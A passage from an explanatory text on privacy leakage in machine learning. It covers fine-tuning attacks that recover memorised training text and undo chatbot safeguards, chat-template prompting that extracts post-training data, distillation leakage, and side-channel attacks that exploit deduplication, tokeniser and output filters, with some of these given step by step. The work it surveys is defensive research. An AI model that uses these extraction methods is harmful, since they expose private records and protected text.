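The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, which suggests that they were close to appearing in its output. The counter shows one simple way a record can hide another. If two messages contain "my PIN is 4921" and one contains "my PIN is 7350", the counter always outputs 4921. Once the developer deletes the first two messages, it outputs 7350. A developer who deletes what a test finds and retrains the model therefore has to test again, because the first result does not apply to the new model.

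Adding people's data can also make a model leak more of the data it had already trained on. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. Using a sampling method that lets replies vary, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Part of that increase came from addresses that both models had trained on. They also extracted more than seven times as many of the addresses in the first 10% from the final model as from the model trained on that 10% alone. People who agreed early to share their data could therefore face a greater risk as more people agreed.

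### Fine-tuning can bring back older text

Several AI companies let customers fine-tune their models. The customer uploads examples, the company continues training a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the result. The copy also contains whatever the model retained from its earlier training, and fine-tuning can make that easier to extract, so this stage can reveal data that the customer didn't supply.

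*The Janus Interface* (2023) describes an attack that uses fine-tuning to recover personal details from the original training data of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. The attack was cheap and worked better than prompting a model with the words that came before a secret. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's fine-tuning service had effective defences against it. In 2024, as Cooper recounts, Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. Rando aimed to undo the chatbot training that normally keeps such text out of the model's replies.

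Fine-tuning can also make a model output old data when nobody is attacking it. In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues saved their model after every tenth of its training and recorded which email addresses each saved version produced. The model did not produce some addresses soon after training on them, but produced them after it had trained on other text. This effect, which the researchers call assisted memorisation, was about three times as common as immediate memorisation in the later part of training.

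The trigger was usually overlapping text. Across all their runs, the researchers found 177 of these delayed addresses. When they removed the later training passages that contained the names in those addresses and repeated the training, only 10 still surfaced. A new batch of messages that mentions several people called John can bring out an older address that begins with "john". This complicates the idea of protecting private data by training on public text afterwards, since later training often buries earlier records but can also bring some of them back.

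*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), the study whose five-word matches Cooper criticised, tested the effect on books. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. In one experiment, they used only examples from Haruki Murakami's novels. They then asked for passages from other authors' books, giving the models only a summary of each passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning, the longest copied passage from any of the models was more than 460 words.

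Researchers can follow the text through each stage in Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released the model both before and after its chatbot training. Liu's team measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall inside a matching run of at least five words in any of 100 attempts per passage. The pretrained model reached 92% coverage and copied as many as 2,680 words in a row. Chatbot training lowered coverage to 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again, to about 50–80%.

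Liu and colleagues' breakdown of the matches by length supports Cooper's objection. When they fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors, the models covered 48.5% of the average book. But about three-quarters of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% of them, or roughly 3% of the text, lay in runs of 50 or more. The share varies widely between books. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 or more words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*, which chance cannot explain.

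The controls don't settle what the headline figure of 48.5% means. Liu and colleagues compared 30 books with text that the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of unrelated books, and found average coverage of 11%. Chance overlap therefore explains only part of the 48.5%. But this control cannot show whether a summary of the right book supplies enough names and phrases for a model to rebuild short stretches of it.

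Cooper points to a result suggesting that something other than recall affects the measure. After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest copied passage stayed at 18 words. Cooper also faults the study for not testing a book published after the models' training ended.

The long passages are therefore much better evidence than the coverage figures, and they show that fine-tuning can expose memorised text that chatbot training had hidden. The fine-tuning data need not be literary. After fine-tuning on the machine-written stories, Gemini copied up to 64 words in a row from *The Handmaid's Tale* and DeepSeek up to 90, both above the usual 37-word minimum for extraction. A company that offers fine-tuning probably cannot keep memorised books hidden just by refusing to fine-tune on copyrighted ones.

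### Recovering the post-training data

Post-training adds a different kind of data, such as questions with good answers, worked solutions and examples of following instructions. These collections are expensive to assemble, and companies treat them as a competitive asset. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given an almost empty prompt will write out text very close to this data.

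The attack uses the chat template, a set of special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers normally introduce these markers only in post-training. If a user sends only the markers that open a conversation, the model continues with the kind of text that followed them in training, which is a question and then an answer. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but users of a commercial chatbot cannot easily do it because the service adds the template itself.

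The researchers tested OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training data, including 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The procedure had four steps:

1. Send the model a marker for the start of a text, the marker that opens the user's turn and a line break. Repeat this to collect a million outputs.
2. Use a separate model to turn each output and each training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
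3. For each output, find the training example with the most similar embedding. The score is the dot product of the two lists, and a score of 1 means that they are identical.
4. Count the output as memorised if the score is above 0.95, a threshold the researchers chose by hand after reading examples.

Barbero and colleagues used embeddings because character-by-character comparison missed obvious matches. One output repeated a training question about $12^3\times 6^4\div 432$ but changed some of the multiple-choice options. It scored 0.986 by embedding and only 0.70 by character comparison, below the usual threshold of 0.9. They estimate that character comparison undercounts the extracted data by at least a factor of ten. They plot the distribution of embedding scores but do not state what share of the million outputs passed 0.95. In a smaller test, 1,000 outputs from the full template opening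 averaged a best score of 0.892, compared with 0.857 for outputs that began from the start-of-text marker alone.

### Does a similar text show memorisation?

A high embedding score can mean that a model has copied a training example, or only that it has written another example of the same kind. Barbero's team published pairs of texts at several scores, which make it possible to judge:

| Score | What the model wrote | Closest training example |
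|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | A loan at 12% interest costs 5,400 rupees in interest over three years; how large was it? | The same question with the same figures |
| 0.97 | Round −89, 64, 1088 and −193 to the nearest power of 2 | The same task with a different list of numbers |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
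| 0.94 | Friends share a pizza with 16 slices and leave 4 | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices and leave 8 |
| 0.75 | Which musical was "September Song" written for? | Who wrote "Send In the Clowns"? |

The first three pairs count as memorised, but only the first reproduces the content of a particular record. In the last pair, two quite different questions still score 0.75, so an average of 0.892 does not mean the typical output is nearly a copy.

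Whether the second and third pairs count as leaks depends on what needs protecting. A company that wants to keep its training recipe secret loses something if a rival learns which kinds of problem it used and how it worded them. Barbero and colleagues have this loss in mind and deliberately widen the definition of memorisation to include templates and patterns. But if the training examples were medical notes, an output with the same layout and different measurements would disclose nothing about the original patient.

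A control like the one in the previous section would help separate copying from resemblance. Developers could set aside some post-training examples at random, train without them, and see how often the model's outputs still match them. Barbero's team reports no such control, so the overall amount of copying remains unclear.

A match may also come from an earlier training stage, because the best-recovered examples often had close relatives in the earlier training data or appeared in several versions. Even an exact match may not mean that the model saw the text, since *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence that language models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it verbatim in training. The paper describes testing this directly by removing every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the pretraining data, training the model again and checking whether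 it can still complete them.

Barbero's team also tested whether the extracted text was useful. They post-trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 filtered examples and compared it with the same model post-trained on the original data. The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on seven of eight standard tests. On the eighth, which measures how well a model follows instructions, the model trained on extracted data scored 50% and the other scored 66%. A competitor could benefit from such text, but the result does not show that the source model had copied it from its training data, because newly written problems of the same kind could teach the same skills.

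Some of the reinforcement learning results show clearer copying. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning on a public set of mathematics questions. In 100,000 of the model's outputs, the researchers found some of these questions word for word, including a polynomial division with every coefficient intact. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to write the questions.

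They then compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning, as in the snapshot comparison for keyboard models. The probability of some questions rose a million times, from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Here too, a comparison with questions not used in training would show how much of the rise came from a general shift towards mathematics.

Barbero's team suggests how a model might learn a question without training on it directly. Supervised fine-tuning usually counts only the error on the answer $A$ and ignores the question $Q$. The resulting change in the weights still affects the probability of the question, by approximately

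$$\Delta \log P(Q)\approx \eta\,\big(\nabla\log P(A\mid Q)\big)\cdot\big(\nabla\log P(Q)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction that raises a probability fastest. If the two directions are similar, a step that makes the answer likelier also makes the question likelier. In a model with two weights, let the gradients be $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ and the step size 0.01. Their dot product is 4, so the logarithm of the question's probability rises by 0.04, an increase of about 4% in the probability itself. The researchers offer this as speculation, and they have not shown that it explains their results.

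### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. A language model's outputs can include passages from its training data, so the student may train on some of the teacher's original records. The text extracted from OLMo 2 is an example of how this could happen.

Some researchers have proposed distillation as a way to protect privacy. A hospital could train a teacher model on patient records, use it to label a separate public dataset, train a student model on those labels and release only the student, which would never see a patient's record. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested this protection by adapting LiRA, an attack that compares shadow models trained with and without a record. They trained shadow teachers of both kinds, distilled a student from each, and compared how the students responded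 to the record.

Membership inference was less accurate on average against students than against teachers, but some records gained very little protection. For 5% of the teacher's training examples, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 images, less than 5 points on a set of shopping records, and less than 4 points on a set of hospital records. Records that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to be easy to detect in the student.

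The researchers then removed the record from the attack as well. They assumed that the attacker sees only the teacher's outputs on the student's training examples, and never queries any model with the record in question. For a record $j$, they estimated how the teacher's score on each student example $i$ is distributed when the teacher trained on $j$ and when it did not. They then multiplied the likelihood ratios:

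$$\Lambda_j=\prod_i\frac{p^{\text{in}}_{j,i}(s_i)}{p^{\text{out}}_{j,i}(s_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is the score the attacker observes. Most student examples carry no information about a given record and only add noise, so the attack works better with just the few whose scores differ most between the two cases.

One record was a photograph of a red parrot. From the outputs on ten other images, the attack could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot, where guessing would give 50%. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others showed different subjects in similar reddish colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to label such images as birds. The student learns these small errors along with the useful labels. The labels therefore depend on the parrot, even though the student never receives the parrot's image or label.

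A student cannot contain more information about the teacher's records than the outputs it learned from. But Jagielski and colleagues had more success attacking the finished student than attacking the outputs directly. They think training the student makes the information easier to find because the student fills in the gaps between the outputs.

The indirect attack is weak across a whole dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it identified only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 members. It also required 4,000 shadow models, and the main experiments used small classifiers, so the results do not show that an outsider could do the same to a large language model. Even so, they show that a developer cannot assume a record is safe just because the released model was not trained on it.

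Near-copies of the teacher's records in the student's dataset increased the leakage, so removing them is a sensible precaution. The student's own training examples need separate protection, because even an attacker who lacked the teacher and trained a substitute on similar data identified up to 1% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Distillation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on them. This copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and putting the numbers in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning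 on them did not reproduce it. The researchers also proved that, when the two models share starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. These experiments concern broad traits such as preferences, and do not show that a phone number or a medical record can pass between models in the same way.

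## How can filtering the data or the output increase leakage?

Developers filter a model's training data to remove duplicates and suspicious records. After release, they may also block replies that copy training text or reject queries that look like part of an attack. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that these filters can reveal more to an outsider than the model alone would, even when developers install them to protect privacy.

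Filters often compare records with one another, so what happens to one person's record can depend on someone else's. An attacker can plant a record, find out whether the filter removed it, and so learn something about the rest of the data.

For example, the developer of the word counter from the first section might delete every copy of a message that appears more than once. An attacker who suspects that somebody wrote "my PIN is 4921" sends in the same message. If somebody did write it, the filter deletes both copies, and the counter suggests nothing after "my PIN is". Otherwise, the attacker's message stays and the counter suggests 4921. Without the filter, the counter would suggest 4921 in both cases.

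The rule that causes this is an ordinary line of code:

```
if another record nearly matches r then delete r
```

A data filter creates an implicit flow when it uses one person's record to decide whether to keep another's, even though it copies nothing between them. An outsider can detect the deletion through membership inference. Engineers can find this dependence by reading the program, but they cannot find memorisation in the weights that way.

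### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates mainly because models readily memorise repeated text. A filter may detect only exact copies or near-copies too, and it may delete every copy or keep one.

The simplest attack works against a filter that deletes every copy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a cat is in the training data. The attacker needs the photograph and some way to add images to the data, such as posting them on a website that the developer scrapes.

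1. The attacker adds a copy of the photograph with the label "truck".
2. The filter compares images and ignores labels. If the original is in the data, the filter deletes both copies. If not, the mislabelled copy stays.
3. The developer trains the model on what remains.
4. The attacker shows the model the photograph. High confidence in "truck" means that the mislabelled copy survived, so the original was absent.

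An ordinary cat photograph changes a model only slightly, because thousands of other cat photographs in the training data have the same label. A copy mislabelled as a truck changes the model much more, because no other example trains it to call that cat a truck.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the attack with 250 target images from CIFAR-10, training each model on a random half of the collection plus the planted copies. LiRA, the shadow-model attack, uses no planted copies. The table shows the share of members that each attack identified while wrongly flagging one non-member in 10,000.

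| How the developer removes duplicates | LiRA | Best attack with planted copies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Delete every copy | 2.7% | 98.0% |
| Match exact copies, keep one | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Match near-copies, keep one | 2.9% | 90.4% |

Planting mislabelled images helps an attacker only a little when there is no filter (first row), so almost all of the jump to 98.0% comes from the filter. If the developer keeps one of each set of exact copies, the original and the mislabelled copy are equally likely to survive, so the attacker misses about half of the members.

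### Hub and spokes

The researchers attacked a filter that matches near-copies and keeps one. The filter turned each image into an embedding, scaled to length 1, and treated two images as duplicates if the dot product of their embeddings was at least 0.9. The attacker needs images close enough to the target to count as its duplicates but too far apart to count as duplicates of each other, so the researchers arranged eight planted images around the target like spokes.

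Three dimensions are enough to show that this is possible. Let the target's embedding be $(1, 0, 0)$ and give two planted images the embeddings

$$(0.9,\ 0.436,\ 0)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.9,\ 0,\ 0.436).$$

Each planted image's embedding has length 1, and its dot product with the target's embedding is 0.9. The dot product of the two planted embeddings is only $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, below the threshold. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, which leaves room for many more planted images. With eight planted images, the filter keeps all eight if the target is absent, because no two of them match. If the target is present, it links them into one group, and the filter keeps a single image.

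The researchers chose the embeddings first and then adjusted each image's pixels in 1,000 small steps until its embedding came close to the chosen one. They also added a checkerboard pattern to the corner of every planted image, which helped the model memorise the false label.

An attacker does not need to know the exact threshold. A guess $\alpha_{\text{guess}}$ works if the true threshold $\alpha$ satisfies

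$$\alpha_{\text{guess}}^2<\alpha\le\alpha_{\text{guess}},$$

so a guess of 0.9 covers true thresholds from just above 0.81 up to 0.9. When the guess was off by up to 2%, about six planted images still survived on average if the target was absent, and one if it was present. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that varying the threshold at random would not stop the attack. An attacker with no idea of the filter's settings can plant one exact copy, which works to some degree against all the rules in the table.

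Text filters often delete any run of $k$ tokens that occurs in more than one document, and the researchers designed a version of the attack that uses this rule to fill in a missing word. An attacker knows that a medical form reads "patient has ___ since 2019" and wants the missing word. If $k$ is 3, the attacker plants three strings for the guess "diabetes", each between two unusual words:

- zebra *patient has diabetes* violin
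- zebra *has diabetes since* violin
- zebra *diabetes since 2019* violin

If the guess is right, each phrase in italics also occurs in the form, so the filter removes it and leaves "zebra violin" three times. If the guess is wrong, the phrases stay and keep the two words apart. The attacker repeats this with a different pair of words for each possible diagnosis, then checks which pair the trained model assigns the highest probability. The researchers described this attack but ran their deduplication experiments on images.

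### Is removing duplicates still worthwhile?

Debenedetti and colleagues still advise developers to remove duplicates, because they think leaving them in is a far greater privacy risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, supports removing duplicates by citing a 2022 experiment in which privacy attacks were much less successful against models retrained on data without repeated sequences.

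A newer test, *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), found no such benefit from removing duplicates. It took 500 training documents that each contained an email address or telephone number and gave the open model Pythia-2.8B the text just before the address or number. A document counted as leaked if at least one of 32 continuations contained the exact address or number and the model did not also produce it after an unrelated opening. The model leaked 12.8% of the documents, and a version trained on deduplicated data leaked 14.0%, which is not a significant difference. The second version had gone through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, so the extra repetition may have cancelled some of the benefit. Removing duplicates also cannot help somebody whose address appears in only one document.

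Filters also miss many near-copies. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed news articles whose overlap with another article scored 0.80 or more, then retrained a model on the rest. They tested it on articles that were not in the training data but had a near-copy there scoring between 0.70 and 0.80. A membership test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% wrongly flagged 99% of these articles as training data. Deleting an article's closest copies therefore does not remove its content from the model.

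Near-copies also limit what an attacker can prove by planting images. The filter removes the mislabelled copy if anything close enough to the target was in the data, so the attacker learns only that the target or something very like it was there. This uncertainty matters much less for a private photograph than for a news photograph that many sites reprint.

The advice to remove duplicates seems right for data collected from the web. Repeated text is exposed to anyone who prompts the model, whereas the side channel requires an attacker to plant records aimed at one target. The balance may differ for a small, sensitive collection, such as a patient registry, that accepts submissions from strangers. There, the main harm may be learning that one person took part. Deduplication also invalidated the formal guarantee of differential privacy in the researchers' tests.

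### Choosing public data with private data

A filter can expose private records that the model never trains on. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where developers use a small private collection only to choose which public images to train on. One common method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image and keeps those with the highest scores.

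An attacker who has the list of chosen images and a set of candidate private images can rerun the selection with different guesses until the result matches. In the experiments, this recovered every private image that had affected the choice. Many had no effect because they were not the closest match for any public image, including 98% of a set of medical images and 34% of a set of everyday photographs.

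The researchers also attacked the finished model. They picked public images that resembled one private image and gave them unrelated captions, such as "ratatouille". If the trained model showed traces of such a caption, the filter must have selected an image that carried it, which suggests that the private image was in the collection. With 100 private satellite images, the attack identified up to 21.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Training a large model for every test was impractical, so the researchers confirmed once that the captions left a trace and then checked only which planted images the filter selected.

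### Defences against poisoned data

Some filters are meant to detect harmful training data planted by attackers, and these can leak in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one called FoolsGold, which is used in federated learning. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to its weights. An attacker may join under several fake identities and send harmful changes from all of them, so FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose changes look alike.

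To find out whether a particular client is taking part in training, the attacker joins with data similar to that client's. If the client is taking part, its updates resemble the attacker's, so FoolsGold shrinks both and the model barely improves on the attacker's data. If the client is absent, the attacker's updates count in full and the model's loss on that data falls.

The researchers simulated this with five clients, each holding 90 photographs, mostly of one person. The attacker joined in the twentieth round of training with 50 other photographs of the target client's main subject. By comparing the loss over the 15 rounds before and after joining, the attacker could tell with 85% accuracy whether the target was taking part. An attacker who did not use the side channel reached 67.5%, even with a decision threshold set from the results of the same runs.

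The simulation was small, with ten runs for each setting. In a network of thousands of clients, another client's photographs might resemble the attacker's and trigger the defence whether or not the target was present.

The researchers met this problem when they attacked a different defence, which groups similar training images and removes suspicious groups. They planted ten copies of each target and checked whether an eleventh image joined the group. If none did, the target was not already in the training data. But unrelated images sometimes joined too, so only 70% of the targets that the attack flagged as members were members.

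### Tokenisers built from private text

A tokeniser splits text into the pieces that a language model processes, and developers usually build its vocabulary from training text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. An unusual string therefore becomes a token only if the text repeats it often enough. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", which are Reddit usernames.

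Some companies keep their vocabularies secret, but Debenedetti and colleagues found a way to extract one by querying the model. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The attacker states that a favourite colour is red, adds a long stretch of padding and asks for the colour. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, the padding might be 750 copies of a candidate string. If the string is a single token, the padding takes up 750 tokens and the model can still answer "red". If it is two tokens, the padding takes up 1,500 and pushes the first sentence out of range, so the model cannot answer. Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way took about 820 million queries, but working out how it splits a particular text took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

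Attackers often don't need to extract a vocabulary, because many companies publish theirs so that customers can check their bills. Tong, Du and colleagues (*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether a published vocabulary reveals which websites went into it. They built tokenisers from random halves of 4,133 websites and attacked them with 96 shadow tokenisers, which took little more than two hours to train. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the attack reached an AUC of 0.771, where random guessing would score 0.5.

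Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 0.875 by concentrating on rare tokens. Their reasoning treats the vocabulary as a frequency filter. If $C$ is all the training text, $D$ is one website's text and $\theta$ is the number of occurrences needed, then a string $t$ becomes a token when

$$\text{freq}_{C\setminus D}(t)+\mathbf 1[D\subseteq C]\,\text{freq}_D(t)\ \ge\ \theta.$$

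The first term counts occurrences outside the website, and the second adds those on the website if it was in the training text. With a threshold of 1,000, a username that occurs 700 times elsewhere and 400 times on one forum becomes a token only if the forum was included. A common word passes the threshold either way, so its presence in the vocabulary doesn't reveal whether the forum was included.

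Deleting rare tokens is the obvious defence, but it works well only if many are deleted. When developers removed tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, Jain and colleagues adjusted their attack and still reached an AUC of 0.768. Lowering the AUC to about 0.59 required removing roughly 115,000 tokens. These attacks identify whole websites, and one person's message will rarely make a string common enough to pass the threshold. A small private dataset with unusual vocabulary, such as medical notes, could be more exposed.

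### Filters that block training text

Some services check each reply against the training data and block any long match. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if such a filter blocks every 20-token sequence from the training data, any 20-token sequence the system prints cannot have been in that data. An attacker who gets the system to print a passage of at least 20 tokens therefore knows for certain that it was not in the data.

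Proving that a passage was in the data is harder, because even without a filter the model may not print the passage if it assigns the text a low probability. If users can switch the filter off, the attacker prompts the model with the start of the passage, once with the filter on and once with it off. If the model completes the passage only when the filter is off, the filter must have blocked a match. If the filter is always on, the attacker repeats the passage several times in the prompt and stops just before the end of the last copy. For the sequence ABCD, the prompt would be "ABCD ABCD ABC". Any capable model should continue with D, so a different continuation points to the filter.

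The researchers used this method to date the data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They sampled several years of changes to tqdm, a popular code library, and tested which ones Copilot could reproduce with its filter on. It could reproduce every change made after October 2021, but many earlier ones triggered the filter. They concluded that GitHub had collected Copilot's training data up to that month, which was also the cut-off for OpenAI's models at the time.

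Strictly speaking, the experiment dates only the collection that the filter checked. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) described the filter as blocking suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, which need not be the same as the training set. The researchers' reading that the date also applies to the training set is plausible because the date agrees with OpenAI's cut-off.

GitHub now compares suggestions with an index of all public repositories on GitHub, refreshed every few months, so a blocked suggestion no longer shows that the model trained on the code. Most matches reveal nothing secret because the index excludes private repositories. Users can also choose to see the matching code with a link to its source instead of having it blocked. However, the index can contain code that its owner has since deleted, so a block could in principle confirm a guess about that code.

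### Private keys that the model never learned

A filter's list can expose secrets that the model has not memorised. Debenedetti and colleagues imagined that GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, had a permanent filter and that its training data contained private cryptographic keys. They put every 20-token sequence from the real training data into the filter, then added 1,000 newly generated keys that the models had never trained on.

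The attacker starts with the standard header that opens such a key file and tries each possible next token, using the repetition trick to see whether the filter blocks it. A blocked token is probably the next part of the key, so the attacker adds it and repeats. Each test was right more than 99.9% of the time, but each step has over 10,000 possible tokens, so even an error rate of 0.05% would leave about five false candidates. The attacker tries the most common tokens first and goes back when a path fails. Wrong paths fail quickly because the filter has no continuation of a wrong key to block.

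The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key on average. It worked almost equally well on models with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights, as one would expect if the secret is in the filter, so training the model more carefully would not have helped.

### Filters that compare users' queries

Filters can also expose what people type or upload after a model's release. Some attackers try to fool an image classifier by sending many slightly altered versions of the same picture. One defence stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects queries too similar to earlier ones. It compares queries from all users, because an attacker could otherwise spread the versions over many accounts.

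An attacker who suspects that another user has uploaded a certain image can therefore upload it too, and a rejection suggests that it was already there. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users' queries, then ran the attack on those and 1,000 others, and it classified all 2,000 correctly. The attacker must already have the image or something very close to it, so the attack can confirm a suspicion about a leaked document or a medical scan, for example, but can't be used to browse other people's uploads.

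A tool that detects AI-written text by searching a store of all of a model's past output has the same weakness, because it can confirm that the model gave a particular reply to somebody else. Comparing queries only within each account would stop the leak between users, but attackers could then evade the defence by using several accounts. The researchers suggest rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, but they did not test this.

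### What a developer can change

Developers can remove the dependence between people's records by setting a filter's rules from public data, or by comparing each person's records only with their own. Both methods make the filter less useful. For example, a deduplication filter that works within each contributor's data would keep the passages that many people post, which are the ones models memorise most easily.

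Another option is to add random noise to the filter's scores. Wahdany and colleagues did this with the similarity scores that choose public images, calibrating the noise for differential privacy. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their attack identified 98.4% of the private images without noise, 5.4% with a little noise, and 1.1%, about the level of guessing, with more. Deleting the most exposed private images instead did not prevent leakage. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, note that private versions of such filtering steps can be hard to build correctly and may need more data than the training itself. They instead keep the ordinary filter and calculate how much it weakens the privacy guarantee. This works best when one record can affect only a few others.

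The most direct fix for output filters is to keep secrets off the filter's list. Developers can search for keys and passwords before they build the training set or the filter, and protect the list as carefully as the data it came from. Query limits would also slow key extraction, since the attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

Developers can also discourage copying during training, which leaves no list to probe. The open language model *Apertus* (2025) was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the error calculation so that the model does not learn long passages as unbroken sequences. Its developers found no word-for-word memorisation of passages repeated up to 128 times, even with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Their tests measured copying, so they do not rule out membership inference.

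## Why do networks use features the task does not need, and what do these features reveal?

A hand-written program can depend only on the inputs its author gave it. Suppose somebody sorts bird records with a rule that reads three fields:

```
if webbed_feet = 1 and bill_length > 4 and leg_length > 5
then print("waterbird") else print("landbird")
```

The program never receives the photograph, so its output cannot depend on the scenery behind the bird, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. A neural network for the same job usually receives every pixel, so its code allows the output to depend on all of them. Training gives more weight to whatever lowers the error, including the lake if most photographs of waterbirds show one.

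An extraneous feature is a property of the input that the task does not need but the model can use. Researchers often call such features spurious. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) cites the known case of networks that learn to associate waterbirds with water after training on photographs of the birds beside it.

A network that relies on lakes reveals something general about its training photographs. But if only one or two photographs contain a feature the task does not need, the network's use of that feature can reveal that those photographs were in the training data, or what else they showed.

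### A two-feature example

Suppose a model predicts whether a photograph shows a certain politician by computing $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The useful feature $x_1$ measures how clearly the politician's face is visible, from 0 to 1. The extraneous feature $x_2$ is 1 if the background is pink and 0 otherwise. Record A shows the face clearly against a plain wall, so its features are $(1,0)$. Record B shows the politician from behind against a pink wall, so its features are $(0,1)$. Both are labeled 1.

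For a model like this, gradient descent that starts from weights of zero ends at the smallest-norm fit, meaning the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that match every label. Matching both records requires the weights $(1,1)$. Anyone can submit a pink background with no face, $(0,1)$, and get a score of 1. If training had left out record B, the smallest-norm fit would be $(1,0)$ and the same query would score 0.

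Now suppose record B shows half of the face, so its features are $(0.5,1)$. Record A still fixes the first weight at 1, so the face accounts for 0.5 of record B's label and the pink background must account for the other 0.5. The extraneous feature accounts for whatever part of the label the useful feature does not.

| Training records | Weights | Score for a pink background alone |
|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 0 |
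| A and B, face hidden: (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| A and B, face half visible: (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| A and B, face fully visible: (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| B only, face fully visible: (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The last row shows that the rest of the data matters too. When B is the only record, the face alone could explain its label, but the smallest-norm fit splits the weight equally between the face and the background. Adding record A corrects this, because A has a face without a pink background and also has the label 1.

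### When does a model memorise an extraneous feature?

Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, proved a general version of this result for records with two independent parts, a core that determines the label and an extraneous part that carries no information about it. In their experiments, the core was a small image, such as a handwritten digit, and the extraneous part was a border of random noise. They gave the trained model the border of a training image with all other pixels set to zero. The noise is unrelated to the label, so if the model still tends to return the right label, it must have memorised which border went with which label.

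Their theory covers models that fit every training record exactly and learn only how to weight a fixed set of features. Let $z$ be a training record with label $g$, and let $z^s$ be a query that keeps only its extraneous part. Let $f$ be the model that trained on all the records and $f_{-z}$ the model that trained on all of them except $z$. Then

$$f(z^s)=f_{-z}(z^s)+\gamma\,\big(g-f_{-z}(z)\big).$$

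The bracketed term is the error the model would make on the record without training on it. The factor $\gamma$, which Bombari and Mondelli call feature alignment, measures how similar the model's features are for the query and the record after removing what the other training records account for.

The half-visible face illustrates the formula. Without record B, the weights are $(1,0)$, so the model scores B at 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, and the pink background alone at 0. Setting aside record A removes the face from the comparison and leaves only the pink background, which the query and record B share completely, so $\gamma=1$. The formula gives $0+1\times0.5=0.5$, as in the table.

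The link between the model's answer to the border and the true label is therefore at most $\gamma$ multiplied by the model's typical error on new records and the spread of the labels. The smaller those errors are, the less the model can memorise extraneous features. Bombari and Mondelli proved for two standard kinds of model that $\gamma$ stays above zero whenever the extraneous part makes up a fixed share of the input. They conclude that such models memorise extraneous features as long as the models make errors on new data.

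In the experiments, training on more images raised accuracy on ordinary test images and lowered accuracy when the network was given only the borders. The same happened in convolutional and other multi-layer networks, which the proof does not cover. The proof also does not cover extraneous features that correlate with the label, such as the lake behind a waterbird.

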